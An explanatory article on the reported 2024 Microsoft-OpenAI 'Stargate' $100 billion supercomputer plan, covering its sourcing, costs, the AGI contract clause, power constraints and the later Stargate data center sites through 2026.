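# "AI #58: Stargate AGI" and the reported $100 billion Microsoft-OpenAI supercomputer

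## What did the March 2024 report say about Stargate?

"AI #58: Stargate AGI" is the early April 2024 issue of a weekly roundup of artificial intelligence news by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. On 29 March, the technology news site The Information had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were planning a supercomputer called Stargate that would cost up to $100 billion. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means an AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person.

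Mowshowitz was a competitive gamer and then a trader before he became a professional writer. In a July 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he said the AI series grew out of the COVID posts he began writing in 2020. When those wound down, he joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace them, and his readers accepted the offer. By the time of the interview, he was writing more than 10,000 words a week. He wanted people to be able to ignore AI news, check in once a week and still learn what mattered.

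On his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz says he usually starts with what language models are and are not useful for, then moves on to everyday harms and benefits and to new products and deals. He also covers catastrophic risks from AI. *AI #64*, six issues after the Stargate one, had sections on deepfakes, jobs, regulation and the control of systems smarter than people. The latest issue, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), came out on 3 December 2026. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him to its podcast audience as someone who had followed AI as closely as anyone in the world. But he works fast and largely from other people's reporting. He warns that he cannot fully check every item and tells readers to go to the original source where it matters, which for Stargate is The Information's article.

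### Why AI companies need so many chips

A company produces a large language model through a training run, a single long computation that adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers inside the model so that it predicts its training data better. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, each about three quarters of a word. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, puts that at roughly 112 million novels.

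The work suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics, do this much better than general-purpose processors, and Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI chip in early 2024. One chip is far too slow for a whole training run, so developers divide the calculation among thousands of chips, which must keep passing partial results to one another at high speed. Besides the chips, the developer or its cloud provider needs buildings to house them, specialised networking to connect them, cooling and a large supply of electricity. Running the finished model requires additional chips, because every answer to a user takes further computation.

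By early 2024 the leading companies were betting on scaling, which means improving models by training them with more data and more processing power, known in the industry as compute. One of the cloud companies in the FTC study wrote in an internal document that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources" available. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost closer to $1 billion each, and that he expected $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A company betting on scaling has a reason to make each cluster much larger than the last and to start planning it years in advance. Supply was also tight, and some developers had reportedly waited months for servers with AI chips in 2023.

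### Microsoft's role in early 2024

OpenAI got most of its compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined the relationship. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA found that Microsoft had for years been the exclusive provider of most of OpenAI's compute and could use that position to exert a high degree of influence over the company. The CMA did not find that Microsoft had gained actual control. In January 2025, a right of first refusal replaced Microsoft's exclusivity on new capacity (Microsoft, 2025).

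Microsoft had already built supercomputing hardware for OpenAI before the report. In 2020 it disclosed a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics cards, which the companies ranked among the five fastest in the world. By March 2023 it had upgraded that system with tens of thousands of Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. According to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to build ‘Stargate’ supercomputer with millions of chips for OpenAI* (2024), Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said the cost was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars. Microsoft also used the hardware to train its own models and rented it to other cloud customers.

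Microsoft was also OpenAI's main funder, with commitments since 2019 totaling $13 billion by September 2024. FTC staff examined this partnership alongside Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They describe agreements that require the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The investor receives equity and a share of revenue, and the developer gets discounted compute. Not every term applies to all three partnerships, but the general arrangement explains why Stargate took the form it did. If OpenAI wanted a far larger machine in early 2024, the obvious way to get one was for Microsoft to pay for it, build it and run it.

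### The article and its sources

Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati wrote the article for The Information. It relies on anonymous sources, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Three people who had taken part in private conversations about the proposal told the reporters that executives at Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data center project that would contain a supercomputer with millions of specialised server chips to power OpenAI's AI.

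The $100 billion figure is less well supported than the existence of serious talks. The Information attributes the figure to two people, one who had spoken about the project with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and one who had seen some of Microsoft's initial cost estimates. It reported that the project "could cost as much as" that sum, so the number that made headlines around the world was an upper figure.

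Gardizy and Efrati added that Microsoft would likely finance the project, which would be in the United States and cost 100 times more than some of the biggest data centers then operating. This implies that those data centers cost about $1 billion each.

Executives discussed launching Stargate in 2028 and expanding it by 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer*. After the expansion, it could need up to five gigawatts of electricity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

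The trade publication Data Center Dynamics described the project as still in its early stages, although the companies had been discussing it since at least the previous summer. Microsoft had not chosen a location or decided between a single building and several on one campus. No one had settled on the chips, which could come from Nvidia, its competitor AMD or Microsoft's own designs. The plan called for packing chips more densely than Microsoft's data centers could then support, which would produce more heat than they could handle. OpenAI also wanted to connect the chips with standard Ethernet cables instead of InfiniBand, Nvidia's proprietary system. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly planning $100 billion datacenter project* described this as a possible attempt to depend less on Nvidia.

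### Five phases

Stargate was the last and largest of five phases in Altman and Microsoft's supercomputer plans, and in March 2024 they were in the middle of the third, according to the Deccan Herald's *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project*, a Reuters story about the report.

Phase four was a smaller supercomputer for OpenAI that Microsoft was already working on and planned to launch around 2026. Its probable site was Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft had recently won approval for a $1 billion expansion of its campus there and bought another 1,000 acres nearby. The completed machine could cost about $10 billion, ten times the price of the large data centers in The Information's comparison. Phase four was also more certain than phase five, because Microsoft had land and building permission for phase four but neither for phase five.

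Much of the money for both phases would go on chips. Reuters noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just priced the company's new B200 chip at $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, two million chips would cost $60 billion to $80 billion, and three million $90 billion to $120 billion, excluding buildings and power. "Millions of chips" and "as much as $100 billion" are therefore roughly consistent. This is only a rough check, because a machine for 2028 would use later chips, and Microsoft could have saved money by using its own.

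### What it would cost Microsoft

The whole plan could cost more than $115 billion, according to the Deccan Herald story and Data Center Dynamics. Tom's Hardware applies that figure to Stargate alone, but it fits the whole plan better, since $100 billion for phase five and $10 billion for phase four already come to $110 billion.

According to The Information, $115 billion was more than three times what Microsoft spent on servers, buildings and other equipment in 2023, which puts that capital expenditure at no more than about $38 billion. Data Center Dynamics reports around $50 billion a year for Azure's data centers, chips and networking, but this measures something different, and the "more than three times" comparison applies only to the first figure.

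The plan would have cost an average of about $19 billion a year over the six years in which the companies meant to build the series. Microsoft's capital expenditure reached $19 billion in the quarter from April to June 2024 alone, nearly all of it for cloud and AI, according to company statements quoted in the FTC report. Spending on the plan would have been uneven, since most of the money was for a machine due in 2028. Still, Microsoft could afford the total in a way that OpenAI could not, since OpenAI's total funding from Microsoft was about an eighth of that amount.

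### The condition on OpenAI's progress

Microsoft had not committed to phase five. One source told The Information that Microsoft's decision would depend in part on whether OpenAI could significantly improve its AI's capabilities. The Decoder goes further, saying OpenAI would have to achieve some sort of "superintelligence", a term that usually means an AI well beyond human ability. The Reuters, SiliconANGLE, Data Center Dynamics and Tom's Hardware accounts do not use the word.

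If Microsoft was waiting for significant improvement, it was acting like a cautious investor and paying for the next stage once the previous one had delivered, whereas no company had built superintelligence or could put a date on it. Significant improvement fits the schedule better. According to an early Reuters account on NDTV, OpenAI expected its next major upgrade to land by early 2025, which would have given Microsoft something to judge well before a 2028 launch. The condition comes from only one source, so its exact terms remain uncertain. It was separate from the term about AGI in the two companies' existing contract.

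Some OpenAI executives also believed that more servers would themselves lead to better models. With enough capacity, they thought, the company could use its existing AI to generate synthetic data, meaning text or other material produced by a model, to train later models. If that worked, more compute would also help relieve a shortage of training data. However, OpenAI stood to receive the servers, and accounts of the article cite no experimental results that support the executives' belief.

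### Microsoft's reply

Frank Shaw, Microsoft's chief communications officer, told The Information that the company was "always planning for the next generation of infrastructure innovations" but, as Tom's Hardware noted, did not comment directly on Stargate. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Stargate was a plan under discussion when Mowshowitz named his roundup after it. Neither company had announced it, and Microsoft, which would probably pay for it, had not agreed to do so. The Stargate that OpenAI announced in January 2025 was a separate venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

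## Was $100 billion a sensible bet?

Stargate would have committed Microsoft to a machine years before anyone knew how good the models trained on it would be. The argument for taking that risk was that each generation of OpenAI's models had used far more compute than the one before and had been more capable. The gains were also fairly predictable. A language model's error in predicting text falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its training compute grows tenfold, so a company can estimate how much a larger training run will help before paying for it. But each further gain of that size needs about ten times as much compute, which makes progress expensive.

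Jeremy Kahn's *Is Microsoft’s $100 billion ‘Stargate’ OpenAI supercomputer AI’s ‘Star Wars’ moment?* (2024), a Fortune newsletter, cites Altman as saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost more than $100 million to train, on clusters for which Microsoft had paid several hundred million dollars or more.

Stargate would cost at most a few hundred times as much as GPT-4's clusters. It would cost about a thousand times as much as GPT-4's training, but that comparison is misleading because the $100 million spent on training paid for one run, whereas a cluster can carry out many runs and also answer users' questions.

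Rivals were also increasing their spending. Jack Clark, then head of policy at Anthropic, wrote in his weekly newsletter (*Import AI 367*) that companies such as Amazon were already spending close to $100 million on single training runs and were looking ahead to $1 billion runs. Even so, $100 billion was a huge amount for one project. Kahn noted that it was twice what Microsoft was on pace to invest in 2024, and that the oil company Saudi Aramco had spent about $50 billion on capital projects the year before.

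### The sceptics

According to Kahn, sceptics argued that a single OpenAI model would have to be AGI to justify spending that much on one data center. Some of them doubted that anyone could build AGI within the next decade, so they predicted that such an investment would look foolish.

Kahn quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of most neural network approaches to AI, as calling Stargate "the second worst AI investment in history". Marcus ranked self-driving cars as the worst. Companies had spent more than $100 billion on them, and they still ran in only a few places. Marcus was more tentative in his own post, *The Second Worst $100B Investment in The History of AI?*, where he posed the claim as a question and said only that the money lost on cars "may see company before the end of the decade".

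Kahn objected that many investors and companies had shared the spending on self-driving cars, while Stargate "would be all Microsoft". The comparison therefore makes Stargate look less risky than it would be, at least for Microsoft. But Microsoft planned to spend in phases and could stop before the largest one.

Marcus had two main reasons for his doubts. He expected that a $100 billion language model would still reason and plan poorly in unexpected situations, much as self-driving cars handle ordinary situations well but struggle with the endless variety of unusual ones. He also thought that, on many tasks, it would do only slightly better than a $1 billion or $10 billion model while costing much more to run, so most customers would not pay the difference. He guessed that the plan's backers believed $100 billion would buy AGI and that customers would "pay literally anything" for it, and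 he doubted both. He added that, if he was right, the project would delay AGI by drawing talent away from other approaches.

The economic argument is stronger than the argument from self-driving cars, but both Marcus and the sceptics in Kahn's account treat Stargate's cost as the price of one model. Microsoft could have used the machine for several generations of models and rented out spare capacity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) gives Google's figures for how long such equipment lasts. Servers and networking make up about 65% of Google's technical investment and generally last six years, while data centers make up the rest and last seven to 40. On those figures, a $100 billion machine would lose roughly $12 billion to $16 billion in value each year, before electricity and staff. Microsoft would have needed to earn at least that much from it a year, which is a large sum but does not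 obviously require AGI.

### The AGI term in the contract

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI strengthened the sceptics' case. They thought only AGI could repay the investment, but Microsoft had rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. Once OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI, OpenAI would no longer have to share that technology with Microsoft. If the sceptics were right, Microsoft would therefore lose its money whether or not OpenAI achieved AGI. Kahn concluded that Microsoft must expect a very capable model that still fell short of AGI.

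The term dated from 2019, when OpenAI said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Simon Willison, 2026) follows its wording from then on. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but Willison points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

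The companies had a more concrete test, though outsiders did not know about it when Kahn was writing. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion in total. Under that test, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could generate those profits, so the problem was smaller than Kahn thought. Microsoft could still lose its rights before receiving its share, because a system can be able to generate profits long before any investor is paid. Fortune (2025) says that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

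The companies have since removed most of the problem. Under terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would include models built after AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.

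In April 2026, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the revenue-share payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", subject to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder says outright that it is gone.

In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's risk is now that competitors can sell the same models, whereas in 2024 it was that OpenAI would build something too good to share. Microsoft has also begun building its own frontier models, as *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Tim Sweezy, 2026) reported in June.

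### Would the spending drive rivals out?

Kahn thought Stargate might matter even if the machine disappointed. He compared it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a space-based missile defence system that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. Most of the technology did not exist, and the US later abandoned the project. Early estimates put the cost at $30 billion over six years (about $93 billion in 2024 dollars) and between $100 billion and $1 trillion over ten. According to Kahn, many analysts believe the projected cost persuaded Soviet leaders that their economy could not keep up with America's.

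Kahn suggested that a $100 billion data center could have the same effect on Microsoft's competitors. Profit margins were around 35% at Microsoft and Meta and 24% at Google, but only 8% at Amazon. He asked whether Amazon would spend $100 billion to match one Microsoft data center, and what would happen when the next one cost $200 billion. He expected China to respond differently, by trying other algorithms and chips or by stealing American models.

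Amazon did not drop out, and it expects to spend $220 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, the most of any company compared in Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Google's parent Alphabet plans to spend up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. Kahn pointed out that $100 billion was two-thirds of what Amazon's cloud business planned to spend on new data centers over 15 years. Amazon now plans to spend more than that 15-year total in one year, mostly on the cloud business. Microsoft's planned spending equals the price of Stargate about every seven months.

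The comparison with missile defense failed because data centers can earn money. A missile shield would have brought the Soviet Union no revenue, whereas Amazon rents its computers to customers and says its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon can also borrow against that growth.

The spending has nevertheless strained these companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that all of the five except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that their capital spending exceeded their cash from operations. According to Fitzgerald, the combined 12-month free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell 70% in a year, to about $62 billion. Still, the companies have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027. Kahn may yet be right about a later round, but $100 billion was far too little to deter these competitors.

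### AI as heavy industry

Clark drew a different lesson from the Stargate report. He wrote that at this level of capital spending, AI would come to resemble oil extraction or mining, industries that end up with very few companies, heavy regulation and close ties to governments' industrial policy. He doubted that any company would openly release a model that had cost $1 billion or more.

He was largely right about the concentration of spending, since very few companies can raise the sums involved. Ollie Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level. Those four and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3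 trillion*.

That has not made the companies selling AI models safe from competition. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI responded in part with aggressive price cuts. According to Fortune (2026), Marcus now compares AI companies to airlines, which have high costs, intense competition and small margins, and depend on outside suppliers for equipment. Airlines also need a lot of capital, and they resemble the AI companies of 2026 more than oil companies with large, secure profits do.

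Clark's prediction about governments is harder to judge. OpenAI did suggest a government backstop for data center financing, although it soon backtracked. But the EU's AI Act and a US executive order had already set compute thresholds when Clark was writing, before any $100 billion machine existed. In the same newsletter, he described a Google method called DiPaCo, which trains one model across many separate clusters. Google had tried it only at small scale. Clark argued that if it worked for much larger models, it would undermine rules designed for a few big, easily monitored data centers.

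### Better models and larger losses

The technical side of the bet has gone well, with models now far more capable than they were in early 2024. GPT-4 mostly answered questions in a chat window, whereas OpenAI now sells agents, models that can work through multi-step tasks such as writing and testing software. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, links OpenAI's recent growth to its new models and agents. Marcus was too pessimistic about what language models would be able to do. But scale alone does not explain the improvement, because developers also changed their training methods, for instance by rewarding models for reasoning their way to correct answers.

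Investors have not yet made their money back. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Cristian Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times its level a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, compared with $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion the quarter before. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, but adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

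The adjusted figure also leaves out $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion.

Anthropic's results are much better. Dina reports quarterly revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The two companies count sales through cloud partners differently, which makes Anthropic's revenue look larger, but this cannot explain the gap in losses. Anthropic's customers come close to covering its operating costs, which is evidence against Marcus's doubt that customers would pay enough for expensive models. OpenAI's losses therefore do not prove that the whole business is unworkable.

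Microsoft is in a different position because OpenAI is both its investment and its customer. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Todd Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft booked $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the same quarter, about 11% of its total. That roughly equals OpenAI's own revenue for the quarter. OpenAI had many other bills to pay, so much of the money it pays Microsoft must come from its investors. If they stopped funding OpenAI's losses, Microsoft would suffer as well. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Jez Corden, 2026) reports that about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue depends on OpenAI.

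Microsoft also has to pay for chips, buildings and power out of this revenue. David Prior (2026) notes in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft does not disclose its profit margin on this business. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion.

Microsoft has made a large paper profit on its OpenAI shares. In October 2025, its stake of roughly 27% was worth about $135 billion, around ten times the $13 billion it had committed. OpenAI has since been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion but has put off a stock market listing until 2027. The value of the stake depends on what new investors will pay for shares in a company that still spends about twice what it earns.

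## Could it be powered, and what was built?

On 28 March 2024, the day before The Information's article appeared, TrendForce's *AI Confronts an ‘Energy Crisis’?* (2024) reported a claim that the US grid could not support even a much smaller machine. Kyle Corbitt, chief executive of the AI startup OpenPipe, had written on X about talking to a Microsoft engineer who, he said, was working on the GPT-6 training cluster. The engineer complained about how hard it was to link chips in different regions. When Corbitt asked why Microsoft did not put them all in one place, the engineer replied that the company could not put more than 100,000 H100s in one state "without bringing down the power grid".

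The claim is second-hand, but we can check it with simple arithmetic. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates in Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training* that an H100 draws about 700 watts, or 1,200 to 1,400 watts including cooling, networking and other equipment. At that rate, 100,000 of them need 120 to 140 megawatts (MW). Bye puts total US supply at around 1,200 gigawatts (GW) in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, so the cluster would use about 0.01% of it.

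Elon Musk's company xAI soon passed the supposed limit, and the grid did not collapse. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, estimates that xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025.

Corbitt's claim was therefore wrong as he reported it. The engineer may have meant something narrower, for example that Microsoft could not find a large enough power connection in any one place, or that the cluster's demand would swing too sharply. Both problems are real and are much worse at Stargate's size.

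### What five gigawatts would run

At Patel's figure for power per H100, the 5 GW that Stargate might eventually have needed would run about 3.6 to 4.2 million H100s, which fits the "millions" of chips in the original report. A machine built in 2028 would use later chips. Patel expected the next generation to need about 2,000 watts each, so 5 GW would run about 2.5 million of them, but each would do far more computation than an H100.

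Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. Suppose that each H100 needs 1.3 kilowatts, so that 5 GW runs 3.85 million of them, and that each performs 8×10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

3.85×10^6 chips × 8×10^14 FLOP per second × 8.64×10^6 seconds ≈ 2.7×10^28 FLOP

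That is more than 600 times the 4×10^25 FLOP that Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s. The assumed speed is about 40% of an H100's peak for low-precision 8-bit arithmetic, because chips run well below their peak while waiting for data. The example also assumes that the whole site works on a single training run, with no breakdowns and no chips set aside for customers. Using 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast on this chip, would cut the total by about half.

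Later chips, however, raise the estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that 9 GW of planned US sites will match the computing power of about 20 million H100s. At that efficiency, 5 GW would match about 11 million, and the same 100 days would yield nearly 8×10^28 FLOP.

### Local connections and sudden swings

Five gigawatts is less than half a percent of US supply, but Stargate would have needed it in one place and around the clock. Bye compares this with New York City's average needs. Large customers have already contracted for much of the existing power, and new transmission lines take about ten years to build. Northern Virginia expected to add about 5 GW for data centers by 2030, and Stargate alone would have used all of it. A utility spokesperson told Bloomberg that some places in the US could fit 1 GW, but finding a site for five "would take some work".

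A site with enough power can still disturb the grid, because the chips in a training run calculate and pause at the same time. They draw full power while calculating and much less while exchanging results or saving a copy of the model. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) cites Meta's experience with a cluster of 24,000 H100s, where such pauses could change demand by tens of megawatts instantly. Grid operators must match supply to demand continuously, yet a fossil-fuel plant can change its output by only 5 to 50 MW a minute. Developers can give idle chips meaningless calculations to keep demand steady, which wastes electricity, or install large batteries, as xAI did in Memphis.

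Data centers can also disconnect from the grid all at once. When a distant fault makes the voltage dip repeatedly, their backup systems may switch them to batteries and then to diesel generators. This protects the computers but suddenly leaves the grid with too much supply. In July 2024, a faulty transmission line caused data centers using 1.5 GW to disconnect from Virginia's grid, and the utility had to take drastic action to prevent a major outage.

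Studies presented to Texas's grid operator in 2025 found that a sudden loss of 2.6 GW across the state, or 2.0 GW in West Texas alone, could cause cascading blackouts. Losing a single 5 GW site would exceed both limits. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would fall far below them, so the engineer's warning makes more sense for Stargate than for the cluster in Corbitt's story.

### Nuclear power, gas or several sites

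Nuclear reactors provide steady, carbon-free power, but a new plant takes 10 to 15 years from planning to operation. Reopening a closed reactor is quicker. Microsoft has agreed to buy all 835 MW from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner expects to restart in 2027. But Bye reports that as few as three closed plants may be suitable for reopening. Small modular reactors are supposed to be faster and cheaper to build, but none operates commercially in the US.

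Pendleton and Schuessler (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Beyond the Hype*, found that the nuclear deals Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced by March 2026 could provide up to 13 GW by the mid-2030s. If every project succeeded, the reactors would generate about 102 terawatt-hours a year, less than 20% of the 560 terawatt-hours in the study's mid-range projection for data centers in 2035. About 5 GW of the total comes from reactors that already run, so the deals would add less new supply than the total suggests, although Meta's money did save one of those reactors from closing.

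Gas plants are faster to build. Bye cites estimates of three to five years or more for a large one, and Florida's 3.6 GW West County Energy Center took five years from its permit to completion. A company that builds its own plant beside the data center also avoids the wait for new transmission lines. But on-site power could add 20% to 40% to the cost of the chips, and a gas plant needs an air-quality permit. Bye still thought gas was the most likely main source for a 5 GW site. Solar and wind would need backup power, and batteries to cover just ten hours would cost more than $5 billion.

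The remaining option was to spread a training run over several sites, each with its own power supply, as Corbitt's engineer was struggling to do. In October 2024, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure, said he thought this was "inevitable" at the scale AI companies were reaching. Albergotti (2024), in *Microsoft Azure CTO*, reports that he thought it might become the only feasible way to train some models. The sites would probably have to be near each other, because even a short delay between them leaves chips idle.

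In the same month, Patel claimed that Microsoft and OpenAI had already solved the problem. He cited Microsoft's deals with fibre-optic companies, worth more than $10 billion, and permits to dig between data centers. This is good evidence that Microsoft was preparing to link its sites, but not that it had trained a model across them. Spreading a training run across sites also doesn't reduce the total electricity it needs.

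### From Microsoft's machine to the Stargate venture

By September 2024, OpenAI wanted the US government to help it build several 5 GW data centers, each of which would cost about $100 billion and hold two million chips. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers*, noted that these figures closely matched the Microsoft plan for Stargate. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation Energy, had heard that Altman wanted five to seven of the data centers. Dominguez said that no one had ever done this and that, as an engineer, he did not believe it was feasible. His company owns the Three Mile Island reactor and sells power to data centers, so he had little reason to understate what the industry could supply.

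President Donald Trump announced the Stargate venture at the White House on 21 January 2025. The name now covered a series of data centers instead of one supercomputer. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX planned to spend $100 billion at first and up to $500 billion by 2029. SoftBank handled the finances and OpenAI the operations. Each reportedly committed $19 billion, leaving lenders and other investors to supply much of the rest.

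The first of them, in Abilene, Texas, was already under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the announcement. The infrastructure company Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Under the 2024 plan, Microsoft would have done nearly all of this except use the chips.

Microsoft became one supplier among several. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*, which covers the five additional sites OpenAI announced in September 2025, describes Microsoft as still OpenAI's primary cloud provider, although the venture was building with other partners. Microsoft also kept building its own large data centers. Its Fairwater site in Atlanta, which it shares with OpenAI, had more computing power than any other known AI data center in October 2025. When OpenAI dropped a plan to expand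 Abilene to 2.1 GW in early 2026, Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

Phase four of the 2024 plan, the smaller supercomputer that Microsoft was likely to build in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, seems to have gone ahead in some form. In June 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues described one of OpenAI's main training clusters, in Texas, as the world's largest single data center building and said it had a "sister" site in Wisconsin. That site is probably Mount Pleasant. The developer Vantage is building a separate 1.3 GW Stargate campus in Port Washington, also in Wisconsin, with Oracle as the chip owner.

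### What is running in Abilene

Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings to OpenAI, with 618 MW of power for the computers alone. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings began operating around 1 November, which would bring that figure to 824 MW, or about 1.2 GW including cooling and other equipment. It estimates the campus's cost at $31.2 billion and its computing power at the equivalent of 1.02 million H100 chips, which would be ten times what the engineer thought a whole state could support.

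The November figure is less certain than Oracle's because Epoch AI inferred it from the pace of construction. Epoch AI has overestimated progress at Abilene before. In April 2026, it thought four buildings were running, but a post by Oracle implied only 200 MW, or two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the correction.

By late November, Epoch AI ranked Abilene second in the world for computing power and third for IT power. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis led both rankings, with 1,246 MW of IT power. No company yet runs a 5 GW site, and Abilene has about a quarter of that capacity.

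### What OpenAI has planned

OpenAI's other large projects are at very different stages, and their capacities are not directly comparable, because some figures count only the computers.

| Site | Stage reached | Planned capacity | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Under construction, with a permit for its gas plant (November 2026) | 1.4 GW of IT power | First building in August 2027, last in November 2028 |
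| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Under construction, with no decision on its air permit by 30 October 2026 | 1.75 GW of IT power | End of 2028 |
| Effingham County, Georgia | Preliminary site plan approved (November 2026) | 3.2 GW | Construction starts in early 2027 |
| SB Energy campus, Ohio | Leased (August 2026) | 10 GW | First 800 MW in 2028, construction through 2032 |

The Texas campus has made the most progress on power. Michael Thomas (2026) reports in the newsletter of Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, that the power company VoltaGrid received a permit on 19 November 2026 for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW. The campus should draw about 2 GW, so the new permit leaves room for spare engines, while the 709 MW permit it replaced covered less than half of the need. The new permit does not mean that any computers are running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*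 showed none in July 2026 and projected 3.6 million H100-equivalents by late 2028.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the campus, also called Project Jupiter, will have the computing power of about 5.1 million H100s in the last quarter of 2028. Because its chips would be several years newer, it would provide more computing power than a 5 GW site full of H100s while using less than half the electricity. Up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells would power the campus, and Cleanview found no public plans to connect it to the grid. Oracle will lease the data centers for 18 years, with OpenAI as the final customer. Satellite images from June showed no finished roofs.

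Reports disagree about the cost of the Georgia project. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) gives a higher figure than the $20 billion in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* (Van Brimmer, 2026). The campus would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta, according to *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026), which reported in August that a problem with utilities had delayed the project. The county has since approved a preliminary site plan, but construction can't begin until after a more detailed review.

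The Ohio campus is by far the largest project and the furthest from completion. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a former uranium processing site. SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. Only 8% of the capacity is due in 2028, about as much as Abilene has now.

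Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW of the Ohio project. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. If SB Energy then had to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion. Nvidia, which sells the chips, is therefore carrying much of the risk that its customer will not need them or will be unable to pay.

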